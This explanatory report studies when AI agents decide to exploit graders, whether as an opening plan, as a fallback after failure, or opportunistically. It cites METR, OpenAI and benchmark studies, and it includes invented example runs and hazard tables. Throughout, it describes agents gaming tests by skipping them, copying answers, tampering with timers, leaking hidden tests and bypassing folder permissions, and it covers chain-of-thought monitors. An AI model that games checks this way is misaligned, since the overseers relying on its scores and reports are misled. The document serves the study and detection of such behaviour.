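# Whether AI agents plan grader exploits in advance or adopt them after repeated failure

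## What counts as a planned exploit, and what counts as a fallback?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, reading and editing files, and using the results to choose its next action until it submits something. A program called a grader then scores the submission. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the grader or the task's setup to get a high score without doing the task. Researchers usually call this a reward hack, though "grader exploit" is a more exact name. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, and they often state there that they will use an exploit before they do it. They may state this either when they find a flaw, before making any honest attempt, or after honest attempts have failed. The timing has drawn interest because a model that sets out to exploit the grader seems to need a different explanation from one that does so when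 it is stuck.

### Agents, runs and graders

The usual vocabulary comes from engineering guides such as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial, or run, is one attempt at a task, and evaluators repeat runs because a model's output varies. A transcript, or trajectory, is the full record of a run, including its reasoning, actions and intermediate results. A grader scores the run. For coding tasks, it is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that each check one behaviour of the code, but a second language model or a person can also score the run.

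The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. In the coding tasks of OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the agent was given a half-finished code repository and told to make all unit tests pass. It alternated between reasoning and actions such as opening or editing a file, so a reader can tell which actions came before and after each sentence of reasoning. An intent statement is a passage in which the model writes that it will, or may, exploit the grader. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model wrote that it could skip every test by adding a few lines to a configuration file, and then added them.

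Much of the skill of such agents comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. How the score came about makes no difference. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, describe the problem as a gap between two quantities. Let R(x, y) be the worth of output y in situation x by the developers' real standard, and P(x, y) the score that stands in for it. The gap is

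Δ(x, y) = R(x, y) − P(x, y),

and reward hacking occurs when training systematically shifts the model towards outputs that maximise P while R gets worse. Unit tests look like a safe choice of P because they are objective, but they are also narrow. A sound program and a trick that passes the same tests earn the same score, so training strengthens both.

The word "reward" can mislead here, because a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, makes this point in a footnote. The model's behaviour in an evaluation is evidence of what it learned in training, where high scores were rewarded. Calling that behaviour a reward hack therefore leaves open whether the model was pursuing reward at the time.

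The central cases of grader exploits are fairly clear. METR found agents rewriting tests or scoring code and obtaining the answers that a grader uses for checking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the score itself rewards the wrong thing from cases where the score is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. This report counts both as grader exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "specification gaming" for the broader class of cases in which an agent meets any objective as literally stated but misses its purpose.

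An inflated score is not enough to show that a behaviour is an exploit, which has to be settled before anyone can say when the exploit began. *SpecBench* (2026) compares the scores of generated programs on tests the agent can see with their scores on hidden tests. One program scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones because it was a lookup table of expected answers, which is clearly an exploit. Such cases were rare, however. Far more of the gap came from programs whose parts worked separately but failed in combination, which involves no intent to exploit the tests. On one task, METR found that the agent often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were on the machine. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but doubted that "cheating" was the right word. It seems right to count them when studying timing, since even an attempt that gains nothing happens at a particular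 point and has a stated purpose.

### Three kinds of exploit

An exploit counts as an opening plan if the agent states its intent before making any serious honest attempt at the task. In one experiment, METR measured something very close to this by counting how often OpenAI's o3 described a plan to exploit the grader in the first text it produced on a task.

A fallback exploit is one that the agent first proposes after honest attempts have failed, giving the failure as the reason. The definition requires the stated reason because most long runs contain failures, so a failure may come before an exploit without causing it.

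An opportunistic exploit is one that the agent first proposes when it comes across a loophole, whether or not it has failed. Without this category, every late exploit would be counted as a fallback, even if the agent simply hadn't found the loophole earlier. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games. In one experiment, three models each played runs of ten games of the word puzzle Wordle, with memory of earlier games. The solution was in a file that they could find by looking around. The models often needed several games before they first found and used the file. They had won some of those games and lost others, and Roth and colleagues attributed the delay to exploration.

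Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, offer the most detailed scheme for marking such events. Their annotators split each offending run into exploit episodes, counting repeated tries through the same channel as one episode. For each episode they record the first observable condition that made the exploit possible, then the positions of reconnaissance, preparation, the first exploit attempt, the first success and the final effect on the outcome. To compare runs of different lengths, they convert positions to a scale from 0, the start of the run, to 1, the end. They find that exploits typically follow a stretch of legitimate work, but they warn that the enabling condition is an observable trigger, not an inference about motive. This caution is right, and it limits what the scheme can show here, because a late exploit attempt after honest work could be a fallback, a response to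 a loophole the agent had just found, or even the delayed execution of an opening plan. Telling these apart requires the intent statement and the reason given in it.

Some runs fit two definitions. If an agent starts by reading the scoring code and immediately proposes an exploit, the proposal is early but also prompted by a loophole. It makes sense to class this as an opening plan because no honest attempt came before it, but it is weaker evidence of a strategy than a proposal made before the agent has seen a loophole. Other runs fit none of the definitions. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) separates explicit reward hacking, which a reader can see in the reasoning trace, from implicit reward hacking, where plausible but fabricated reasoning in the trace hides the exploit. An implicit exploit has no statement of intent to classify, so any count of the three kinds leaves it out.

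### One invented run, told three ways

The following example is invented, though its exploit copies the one in OpenAI's published trace. An agent has 20 steps, each a piece of reasoning followed by an action, to write a function that converts durations such as "1h30m" into seconds. Twelve unit tests check the function, and a scoring script reports the share of tests that did not fail, so a skipped test counts as a pass. In all three versions of the example, the agent adds a few lines at step 17 that skip every test, runs the scoring script at step 18, gets 12 out of 12, and submits at step 20.

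| Event | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First honest attempt | step 6 | step 6 | step 6 |
| First failure | step 8 | step 8 | step 8 |
| Discovery of the loophole | step 4 | step 4 | step 15 |
| Intent statement | step 2 | step 16 | step 16 |
| Exploit | step 17 | step 17 | step 17 |
| Final score | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Kind | opening plan | fallback | opportunistic |

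In version A, the agent writes at step 2, before opening the scoring script, that only the score matters and that it will look for a way to get full marks without a complete function. At step 4 it finds the rule about skipped tests. It still writes a real function, in case the exploit fails. Five tests fail at step 8, and the same five fail after repairs at steps 11 and 14. The agent then exploits the skipped-test rule as planned.

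Version B has the same twenty actions. At step 4, the agent opens the scoring script to see how the tests run and writes in passing that skipped tests do not count as failures. It does not propose skipping tests until step 16, when the same five tests are still failing and it writes that three attempts have not worked and that it will skip the tests instead.

In version C, the agent's first attempt also fails at step 8, but its repairs work. By step 14, eleven tests pass and the agent has written down the cause of the last failure. It first opens the scoring script at step 15, to check how to submit, and sees the rule about skipped tests. At step 16, it writes that skipping the tests would give full marks immediately. The earlier failure is not part of its reason.

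The exploit occurs at 0.85 on the 0-to-1 scale in every version, so its position alone can't distinguish them. The intent statement comes at 0.10 in A and at 0.80 in B and C, which shows that only A began with a plan to use the exploit. Distinguishing B from C requires the time of discovery and the stated reason. The agent knew of the loophole for twelve steps before proposing to use it in B, but for only one step in C.

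The actions in versions A and B are identical, and the runs differ only in what the model wrote. If the model in version A had left out its remark at step 2 and offered the usual excuse at step 16, an observer would have classified the run as a fallback. The classification is therefore only as reliable as the reasoning trace, and separate experiments are needed to test whether traces reflect the real cause.

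It can also be hard to identify when an agent discovers a loophole. In the Wordle games of Roth and colleagues, reading the solution file is itself the exploit, so the agent finds and uses the loophole in one action. They grant that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. As evidence that the behaviour is mostly deliberate, they cite the reasoning traces and the fact that a model that had read the file once almost always read it again. An agent may also leave an available loophole unused. Zheng and colleagues describe a task of matching customer records in which one run built a solution from the data provided while another copied leaked answers from the internet, and both received the full score.

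### Deliberate, early and lasting

All three invented runs are deliberate, because in each the agent writes what it is about to do and then does it. Evidence that an exploit was deliberate does not show that it was planned from the start. After o3 produced one plan to exploit a grader, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges counted 57.1% of the runs of seven frontier agents as reward hacking, and the agents frequently submitted exploits that they recognised as invalid. Both results concern what the model could recognise about its exploit, and neither shows when it first had the idea.

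A plan within one run is also narrower than a goal that lasts across runs. Version A's plan covers fifteen steps of one coding task, and no single trajectory can show whether the same model would start a different task, with a different grader, in the same way. The natural test is to hold the model fixed and vary the situation. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, did this for impatience, using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. The answers are used to compute a discount rate, k, which in humans is stable enough over a year for psychologists to treat it as a trait. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' k by a factor of 2.8 in a fresh conversation and by 12.6 when it followed an earlier round of answers. Ozer and Nti concluded that the models were responding to cues in the conversation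 and had no stable trait of this kind. Impatience about money is very different from exploiting graders, but a claim that a model has a lasting objective would have to pass a similar test.

Three explanations compete for runs like the invented ones:

- Persistent objective: a goal, such as a high score, is in force before the exploit comes up and guides behaviour across situations.
- Learned switch rule: training has left a habit of working honestly first and exploiting when stuck, and the habit needs no represented goal.
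- Situational rationalisation: the model produces a reason at the moment of the exploit to justify it, with no earlier goal behind it.

The order of events might help in choosing between the explanations, because each predicts a different record. If the agent has a persistent objective, it could state its intent before any failure, and even before it sees a loophole, as in version A. If it follows a switch rule, statements of intent should appear after failures and seldom elsewhere. If its stated reasons are rationalisations, they should appear right beside the exploit, and the agent should cite whatever the situation offers, a failure in B or a convenience in C.

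These expectations overlap, though, as Ozer and Nti's criminological parallels show. In the sociologist Robert Merton's account of deviance, the "innovator" keeps an approved goal and turns to illegitimate means when the legitimate ones are blocked. The innovator has had the goal all along, yet the record of his conduct would still look like version B. Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who catalogued offenders' excuses, argued that people use them before the act to suspend a norm they otherwise accept. So an excuse that precedes an exploit in the trace may have helped cause it, but we can't tell from the excuse's position alone whether an older goal was behind the exploit.

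## At what point in a run do exploits begin?

Exploits usually begin after the middle of a run in the few studies that record when they start. The largest of these studies, by Zheng and colleagues, drew on more than 31,000 public agent runs. SkillsBench, which covers a wide mix of tasks, supplied 23,648 of them, and ClawsBench, which tests agents on office work in simulated workspaces, supplied 7,834. The study also drew on automated checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3, a collection of hard command-line tasks, had run in public. Zheng and colleagues kept only runs with a complete record, including the task files, the agent's actions and the grader's output. The contributor of each run proposed a label, three annotators reviewed it independently, and the team settled disagreements. Of the 456 runs left after this process, 314 contained at least one exploit and 80 contained more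 than one, for a total of 419 exploit episodes.

### Dating an exploit

The annotators marked five events in each episode, from reconnaissance to the effect on the outcome, and the timing results cover all of them except preparation.

In one published case, these events happened at different points in the run. An agent had to plan city districts for the video game Civilization VI and save its answer in a folder that its user account could not write to. It first tried to look in a locked folder of reference material, and the system refused. It then explored its container and found a control program that accepted commands without a password, which is reconnaissance. It used the program to upload a throwaway file, which is preparation. Next it uploaded its answer to the protected folder and read the file back, so the attempt itself succeeded, but the grader rejected the file and the run scored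 zero. Dating the start of the exploit still takes judgement, because the refused look at the reference folder could count as an earlier attempt by a separate route.

Reconnaissance starts early in the judged runs, but the median first exploit attempt comes at normalised position 0.60 and the median first success at 0.76. In a run of 50 steps, those positions are steps 30 and 38. The second median leaves out episodes where no attempt succeeded, so the two medians cover slightly different sets of episodes, and the eight-step gap between them is not the typical time an exploit takes to work.

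The annotators also recorded the condition that made each exploit possible. The most common condition they could classify was a file that the grader trusted and the agent could edit. Nearly all the classified conditions were properties of the task files, so they existed before the agent took its first step. These conditions don't show the agent's motive or when it discovered the loophole.

### Do agents exploit only after honest work?

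Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents do legitimate work before they exploit, which is a fair description of their runs. The medians are only weak evidence that agents become more inclined to exploit as a run goes on. If an exploit were equally likely to begin at any step of a 50-step run, the median would be step 25, and the observed median is step 30.

Part of that difference could come from runs with more than one exploit. The 314 runs contain 419 episodes, so about a quarter of the episodes are not the first in their run. These later episodes probably make the median later than it would be if only the first in each run counted.

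A larger problem is that the agent helps decide how long the run is. Suppose that exploits begin at random over 50 steps, but that an agent stops five steps after it begins one. An exploit that begins at step 25 then sits at 25/30, or 0.83, instead of the 0.50 it would have had in a full run. The median over all such runs rises from about 0.5 to about 0.84, although the exploits begin no later. Agents differ widely in when they stop. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran fourteen models on 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, and 91% of the trials ended with the agent's own final submission. GPT-6 Astra used 95% of its time on average, while Inkling used 8%. A normalised position therefore depends on both when the exploit begins and when the agent stops. In the BenchShield corpus, twelve steps were left after the median success, which suggests that agents did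 not usually stop at once but does not rule out a smaller effect.

The corpus also mixes natural exploits with elicited ones, where the agent was prompted to look for an exploit, and Zheng and colleagues don't report timing separately for the two. An agent told to cheat has a plan to do so from the start, by definition. If its first attempt comes at 0.60, that figure measures how long it took to find and build an exploit, not when an uninstructed agent would have thought of one.

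In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models once on each of 38 research tasks, without instructing them to exploit the grader. They looked for the onset of the exploit in 57 of the runs with exploits, defining it as the first recorded step that shows a tendency to exploit the evaluation instead of solving the task. They identified an onset in 51 of the 57. The median onset was 71% of the way through the run, or around step 35 of 50. Of the 51 onsets, 30 fell in the final third of the run, compared with about 17 if they had been spread evenly.

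So elicitation alone does not explain late onset, but early stopping still could, since these agents could submit whenever they liked within a 40-turn limit. Task structure may also matter. On one task, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. An agent usually has to produce something before it can evaluate it, so this kind of exploit tends to come late even if the agent intended it from the start.

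### What early reconnaissance means

The early reconnaissance in the BenchShield runs does not necessarily mean that the agent planned an exploit early and carried it out late. An agent doing the task honestly also has good reason to read the tests, because they show what the program must do. The annotators also knew that an exploit followed, which an observer watching the run would not. If an agent reads the scoring script at step 4 and edits it at step 30, the reading looks like reconnaissance in hindsight, but without the later edit it would look like ordinary preparation.

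To tell the two apart, one would have to compare the openings of runs with and without exploits. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) comes close to this. Its detector converts each run into a list of numbers and uses them to score how much the run resembles an exploit. The researchers deleted one action at a time and recalculated the score to measure how much each action contributed. In a sample of 200 runs, about 54% of the total contribution in exploit runs came from the first 20% of the run, or the first ten steps of 50. Clean runs stayed near zero throughout. In the exploit runs, the agent usually inspected the grader before exploiting it.

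This is good evidence that runs with exploits often look different from the beginning, but weaker evidence that the agent already intended to exploit the grader at that point. An agent that happens to read the grader early is more likely to notice a flaw in it, so early reading could lead to an exploit without any plan. The first ten steps would look the same either way, and only what the agent wrote while reading could help show whether it had a plan.

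### Why 69% is not a base rate

The 314 exploit runs make up 69% of the 456 that Zheng and colleagues judged, but this doesn't show that agents exploit their graders in most runs. The 456 are a small selection from a very large pool, chosen to build a collection of exploits and honest runs for comparison, and 252 of the 314 exploit runs come from Terminal-Bench 3. SkillsBench and ClawsBench together supplied 62 exploit runs out of 31,482, or 0.2%. That isn't a base rate either, since nobody judged most of the remaining runs, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the denominator.

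OWE-Bench gives a proper rate because Cole and colleagues reviewed every trial. They found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912, or 1.3%. In ten of these, a program for reconstructing mechanical parts returned stored copies of the public examples. Cole and colleagues consider these cases the least clear-cut, and the rate without them is 1.0%. They counted a trial only if the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the work. Stated reasoning could support a finding but wasn't required, because models differ widely in how much of it they reveal. They counted attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed, but not trials in which the agent had been told to cheat.

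OWE-Bench's 1.3% rate comes from tasks in which easy loopholes were probably rare. The tasks had already survived attempts to break them, and only 26 of roughly 400 candidates that passed automated checks made it into the benchmark. Language models read the runs first, and people then checked the findings that counted, which guards against false accusations better than against missed exploits. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, a language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome judged 40 runs with 36% accuracy and missed 65% of the exploits. OWE-Bench's reviewers may well have done better, but 1.3% is more likely to be too low than too high.

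Other benchmarks give quite different rates:

| Source | Runs | What counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | 2,912 | deliberate exploit attempt | 1.3% |
| *SWE-Marathon* | 1,300 | any exploit-shaped action | 13.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, tasks with one specific program to write | 18 tasks, 17 models | uninstructed exploit | 2.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, open-ended research tasks | 20 tasks, 17 models | uninstructed exploit | 30.5% |

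*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, also shows that exploit rates depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted work containing a clear exploit in 26.0% of its 200 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5% of its 200. In OWE-Bench the highest rate was 5.3%, for Gemini 4 Argon, and seven of its eleven exploit attempts were on a single task. Rates vary too much by model and task to give a general figure for agents.

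### The hazard: a better measure of timing

A measure of timing should use the runs without exploits as well as those with them, and it should not depend on when the agent stops. Statisticians use the hazard for this purpose. Let T be the step at which the first exploit in a run begins. The hazard at step t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

the probability that an exploit begins at step t given that none has begun before. To estimate it, divide the number of runs in which an exploit begins at step t by the number that reached step t without one.

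*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this measure to a different event, an agent ending an episode of up to 20 steps by making a claim. Runs that reach the limit without a claim count as at risk at every step and then drop out of the calculation, which statisticians call right-censoring. The same treatment would suit a run in which the agent submits honest work at step 20 of a possible 50.

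The following invented numbers show how the hazard would differ between three groups of 1,000 ten-step runs. In the first group, some agents start with a plan to exploit the grader and act on it immediately. In the second, an agent has a one-in-ten chance of finding a loophole at each step and exploits it at once. In the third, tests fail at steps 4, 6 and 8, and some agents turn to an exploit on the next step.

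| Step | Opening plans | Discovery | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The hazard at each step is the share of agents not yet exploiting the grader that begin to do so. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents that form opening plans, 200 begin an exploit at step 1, 80 of the remaining 800 at step 2, and 36 of the remaining 720 at step 3, so the hazard starts high and then falls. If agents instead discover exploits during the run, the hazard stays at 10%, even though the number of new exploits falls from 100 to 90 to 81 as fewer agents remain. If failure leads agents to exploit the grader, the hazard rises after each failed test, from 50 of 1,000 agents to 95 of 950 and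 then 171 of 855.

The hazard would also jump if most agents discovered the exploit at the same stage by opening the scoring script, or if the task changed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents chains of linked tasks, exploit rates rise sharply when the chain reaches five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the agent can't see, such as hidden data, so the agent can no longer verify its own work. These rates compare whole chains of different lengths and are not hazards, but they suggest that risk can jump at a particular step without any failure.

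Another difficulty is that pooling tasks with constant but unequal hazards produces a hazard that falls as runs go on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about agents' risk of failing at a task, which some analysts had concluded falls as the task goes on. Suppose that 500 runs are on a task with an exploit hazard of 0.20 at every step and 500 are on a task with a hazard of 0.02. The pooled hazard is 0.11 at step 1. By step 10, most runs on the first task have already had their exploit, so the remaining runs come mainly from the second and the pooled hazard is about 0.045. This decline could be mistaken for evidence that some agents started with a plan to exploit the grader. Running the same model on the same task many times avoids the problem.

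Pooling of this kind can only make a hazard appear to fall more, or rise less, than it does within tasks. A rising pooled hazard would therefore be fairly strong evidence that risk grows within runs. Researchers would still have to check whether the hazard rose only because agents that were doing well finished early, leaving the struggling ones.

Nobody has yet published a curve showing the hazard of a grader exploit at each step of a run. The BenchShield corpus cannot supply one, because its selection of runs leaves the number at risk at each step unknown. Huang and colleagues include honest runs but have only one run for each model and task, and the tenfold difference between their two kinds of task makes pooling especially risky. OWE-Bench has eight runs for each pairing of model and task, and its released audit data include step numbers, but 38 exploit attempts across 364 pairings are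 too few to estimate the hazard at each step.

### The missing date

Even a good hazard curve for exploits would not show that an agent that acted at step 17 had planned to at step 2. Showing this requires a second curve for when agents first state their intent, and no study found so far dates intent statements by their position in a run. Huang and colleagues come close by linking 24 of their 51 onsets to the agent's recorded reasoning and 27 to something the agent observed, such as exposed answers or a lenient scoring rule, but they report one median for both groups.

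Other studies measure the timing of exploits on different scales. Roth and colleagues identify which game in a series contains the first exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds that reasoning about exploits appears about sixty training steps before sustained exploitation, but each training step changes the model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) finds internal signs of an exploit early in a model's reasoning, but within a single response rather than a run of many actions. METR's count of plans in o3's first text on a task does concern intent within a run, but it can't show how many of the remaining agents formed the intention at step 5 and how many at step 30.

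## What do models write when they turn to an exploit?

Published reasoning traces include all three kinds of exploit, but the mix depends heavily on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 usually proposed an exploit in the first text it wrote on one METR task, while another OpenAI model wrote "Let's hack" only after a long honest attempt had failed. Many traces fall between the two, with the model expecting the honest work to be hard and proposing an exploit without having tried and failed.

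The 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes many exploits that followed failed attempts, and asks how often models use exploits "right out of the gate" instead. Published traces are not enough to estimate that rate, because researchers chose most of them as illustrations. They do show what both kinds of exploit look like, and how easily a short quotation can hide the order of events.

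### Seven excerpts from one training run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind OpenAI's post, gives seven examples from a frontier model in training. The model, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, was working on the repository tasks described earlier. An older model, GPT-4o, monitored the runs during training and flagged attempts to pass the tests without doing the work. It caught 95% of the runs that used either of two very common exploits when given the reasoning as well as the actions, but 60% when given only the actions and outputs.

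This monitor flagged all seven example runs, so they favour cases where the model stated its intent openly. They also come from a model still in training, and the two common exploits had spread to nearly every task.

Baker and colleagues summarise parts of each run and quote others, and their captions describe what led up to the exploit. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prints the wording of three of the excerpts. Together, the two sources allow a rough sorting:

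| What the model wrote or did | What came just before | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Still timeouts … Let's hack" | a long honest attempt with repeated failures | fallback |
| Replaced a software library with an empty imitation | an error from that library | probably fallback |
| "we could fudge" | it saw that the tests checked only one function, and judged a real solution hard | opportunistic |
| Made every result zero | it noticed that the tests expected only zero | opportunistic |
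| Copied a reference solution | it found the solution while looking for relevant files | opportunistic |
| "Hard to implement entire reader" | it judged the real component hard to write | unclear |
| "So the only option: fudge" | the reason for choosing this route is unknown | unclear |

The "Still timeouts" excerpt is the only clear case of an agent using an exploit as a fallback. According to the caption, the agent tried for a while to write a correct solution, failed repeatedly, began to think about an exploit and eventually used one. Almost none of this history appears in the excerpt, which opens with "Still timeouts", goes straight to choosing the "simplest hack", and ends with "Let's hack". OpenAI quoted "Let's hack" by itself in its announcement, as an example of how openly models state a plan to subvert a task. A reader who saw only those two words could easily think the agent had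 planned the exploit from the start.

The caption also implies that the model had considered exploits before it wrote "Let's hack." It was already comparing them by then, so it must have decided to use one earlier or without writing the decision down. The most quotable sentence in a trace is therefore a poor guide to when the intention appeared. The first sentence that proposes an exploit is what matters for timing, and it may be much less striking.

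The library case is a weaker example of a fallback, because a library error is a setback but doesn't show that the agent had seriously attempted the task. The agent went on to delete and replace 19 other files until the tests passed.

Two of the excerpts cite expected difficulty. In the "fudge" run, the model noted that a genuine solution would be "Hard" and then saw how to get past the test. In the "reader" run, it wrote that its exploit was "unnatural but tests might pass". Neither caption mentions a failed attempt. To explain why such reasoning is useful to a monitor, Baker and colleagues use a hypothetical example of the same kind, in which a model remarks that a task seems hard and then suggests skipping some tests. If c is the reasoning written so far, they expect that

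p(exploit | c) > p(honest fix | c),

which means that after those words the model is more likely to go on to an exploit than to a real fix. This would make the remark informative about what comes next. It would not show that the remark made the exploit more likely, because the model might have preferred the exploit before writing anything. For that, one would have to compare p(exploit | c) with the probability of an exploit when the remark is missing.

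In these excerpts, the model says it is trying to pass the tests and doesn't mention reward or training. Baker and colleagues ran a separate monitor to find passages where the model referred to its own training. It flagged only a few hundred samples over the whole training run, and most were false alarms. These traces give little direct evidence that the model was thinking about its training when it chose an exploit, though a model could pursue a high score without describing it as reward.

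### Opening plans in METR's tests of o3

METR's June 2025 report provides the best evidence of plans made at the start of a run. METR tested o3 on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and on RE-Bench, a small set of difficult problems in AI research engineering. It found exploits in 0.7% of HCAST runs and in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30.4%). The RE-Bench rate varied by task, from 25% when o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip to 100% (21 of 21 runs) when it had to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model.

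METR suggested several reasons for the gap between the two sets. RE-Bench agents could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different agent software. Access to the scoring function would make exploits both early and opportunistic, since agents could see the loophole almost from the start.

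METR's count of plans in o3's first text, mentioned earlier, comes from the fine-tuning task. To see whether instructions helped, METR ran o3 20 times with each of five prompts. Rogero reprints the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Share of runs with a plan in the first text |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
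| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The instructions made little difference. With 20 runs per prompt, 70% and 80% are only two runs apart, and even the gap between 70% and 95% could easily be chance. In each run, o3 wrote its first text before any attempt had failed, so in at least 14 of every 20 runs it proposed the exploit before trying to solve the task honestly.

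These are opening plans by definition, though they come from a task that METR already knew was an extreme case. The result fits reasonably well with the 21 runs that all ended in an exploit. If the model had a plan from the start in about four in five runs, it must have formed one later in the rest. This comparison is only approximate because the 21 runs used an earlier version of o3.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes o1-preview using an exploit as a fallback on the same fine-tuning task. The model first tried several times to make the script faster. When that failed, it had the script copy a finished model and add random noise to simulate training. This is only one run, compared with 100 of o3, but it shows that the task alone doesn't determine which kind of exploit appears.

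The essay also describes an o3 run on the graphics-chip task in which failures came after the exploit had begun. The agent "immediately" decided to copy the grader's own answer and labeled this a "cheating route" in a code comment. The first version crashed because of a bug. The agent fixed it, kept refining its program, and eventually decided to tamper with the timer as well. The crash came from the first exploit, and the agent had shown no interest in an honest solution, but a researcher who checked only for an earlier error would classify the timer tampering as a fallback.

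A similar difficulty arises in a third o3 run, on programming-contest problems. One passage begins "The issue arises because" and reads like ordinary debugging. But o3 was debugging code that would replace the grader and always award full marks, so it must have decided to exploit the grader earlier.

METR usually saw only o3's output, because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning. In a pilot to test whether the two agreed, OpenAI ran METR's classifier over 2,752 past queries and shared the reasoning for the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones. The reasoning was terse and often ungrammatical, but METR found that it closely matched the strategy in the output. The output is therefore a reasonable substitute for the hidden reasoning when o3 states an exploit openly, though this check provides little evidence about exploits that o3 never mentioned.

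When METR asked o3 about its exploits afterwards, the answers depended on the task. The ten "no" answers mentioned earlier concerned one plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its actions matched the user's intentions. METR acknowledges that a model might see some tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. Because o3 gave these answers afterwards and in response to a question, they can't show what it had in mind at the start.

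### Plans that span several submissions

A year later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found behaviour that is hard to explain as a single improvised step. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these revealed information about the hidden tests. Such a submission gains the model little unless it uses the information in a later one, so it must at least have expected to make another. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

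An agent that planned an exploit over several submissions may still have formed the plan partway through, after its honest submissions scored badly or after it noticed that the grader's feedback revealed something useful. METR had access to the raw reasoning and reported that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment, but it described the exploits without quoting the text around them. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

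GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. Its exploits were common enough to make METR's main measurement, the time horizon, unusable. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if exploits counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. When METR discarded the runs with exploits, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, which implies that the model had attempted an exploit in every run on them. Long tasks offer more chances to fail and more reason to expect failure, so the model could have turned to exploits after failing or decided to use them early on.

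### Why a 72% rationale rate can't settle the timing

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026), the independent researcher Kunvar Thaman gave 13 models realistic data and programming tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but learned more by imitating good examples.

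Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes contained an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often regard exploits as legitimate problem-solving. However, he did not record whether the rationale came before or after a failure.

The design also leaves less room for fallback exploits than a task with repeated scoring would. The final grader runs outside the agent's workspace, and the agent can't try again after a failing final grade. It can still fail its own checks or run out of ideas while working.

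In each of Thaman's sample rationales, the model looks at a file or folder, notices an easier route and takes it. In one, it calls the shortcut "much more efficient" than searching the logs, and in another, "simpler and more reliable" than rewriting an algorithm. None of the rationales mentions a failed attempt. However, they are not reliable evidence that most exploits follow a discovery, because the appendix describes them as "synthetic reconstructions" of recurring patterns, while the main text calls them verbatim excerpts.

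The recorded actions of one o3 run are more useful. The agent had to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. Without first making an honest attempt, it listed the contents of its workspace, found an answer index that the task had not mentioned, and copied the answers in two calls. When Thaman removed the index, the same agent solved the task honestly. The exploit looks opportunistic, because an agent intent on exploiting the grader might have searched for another route.

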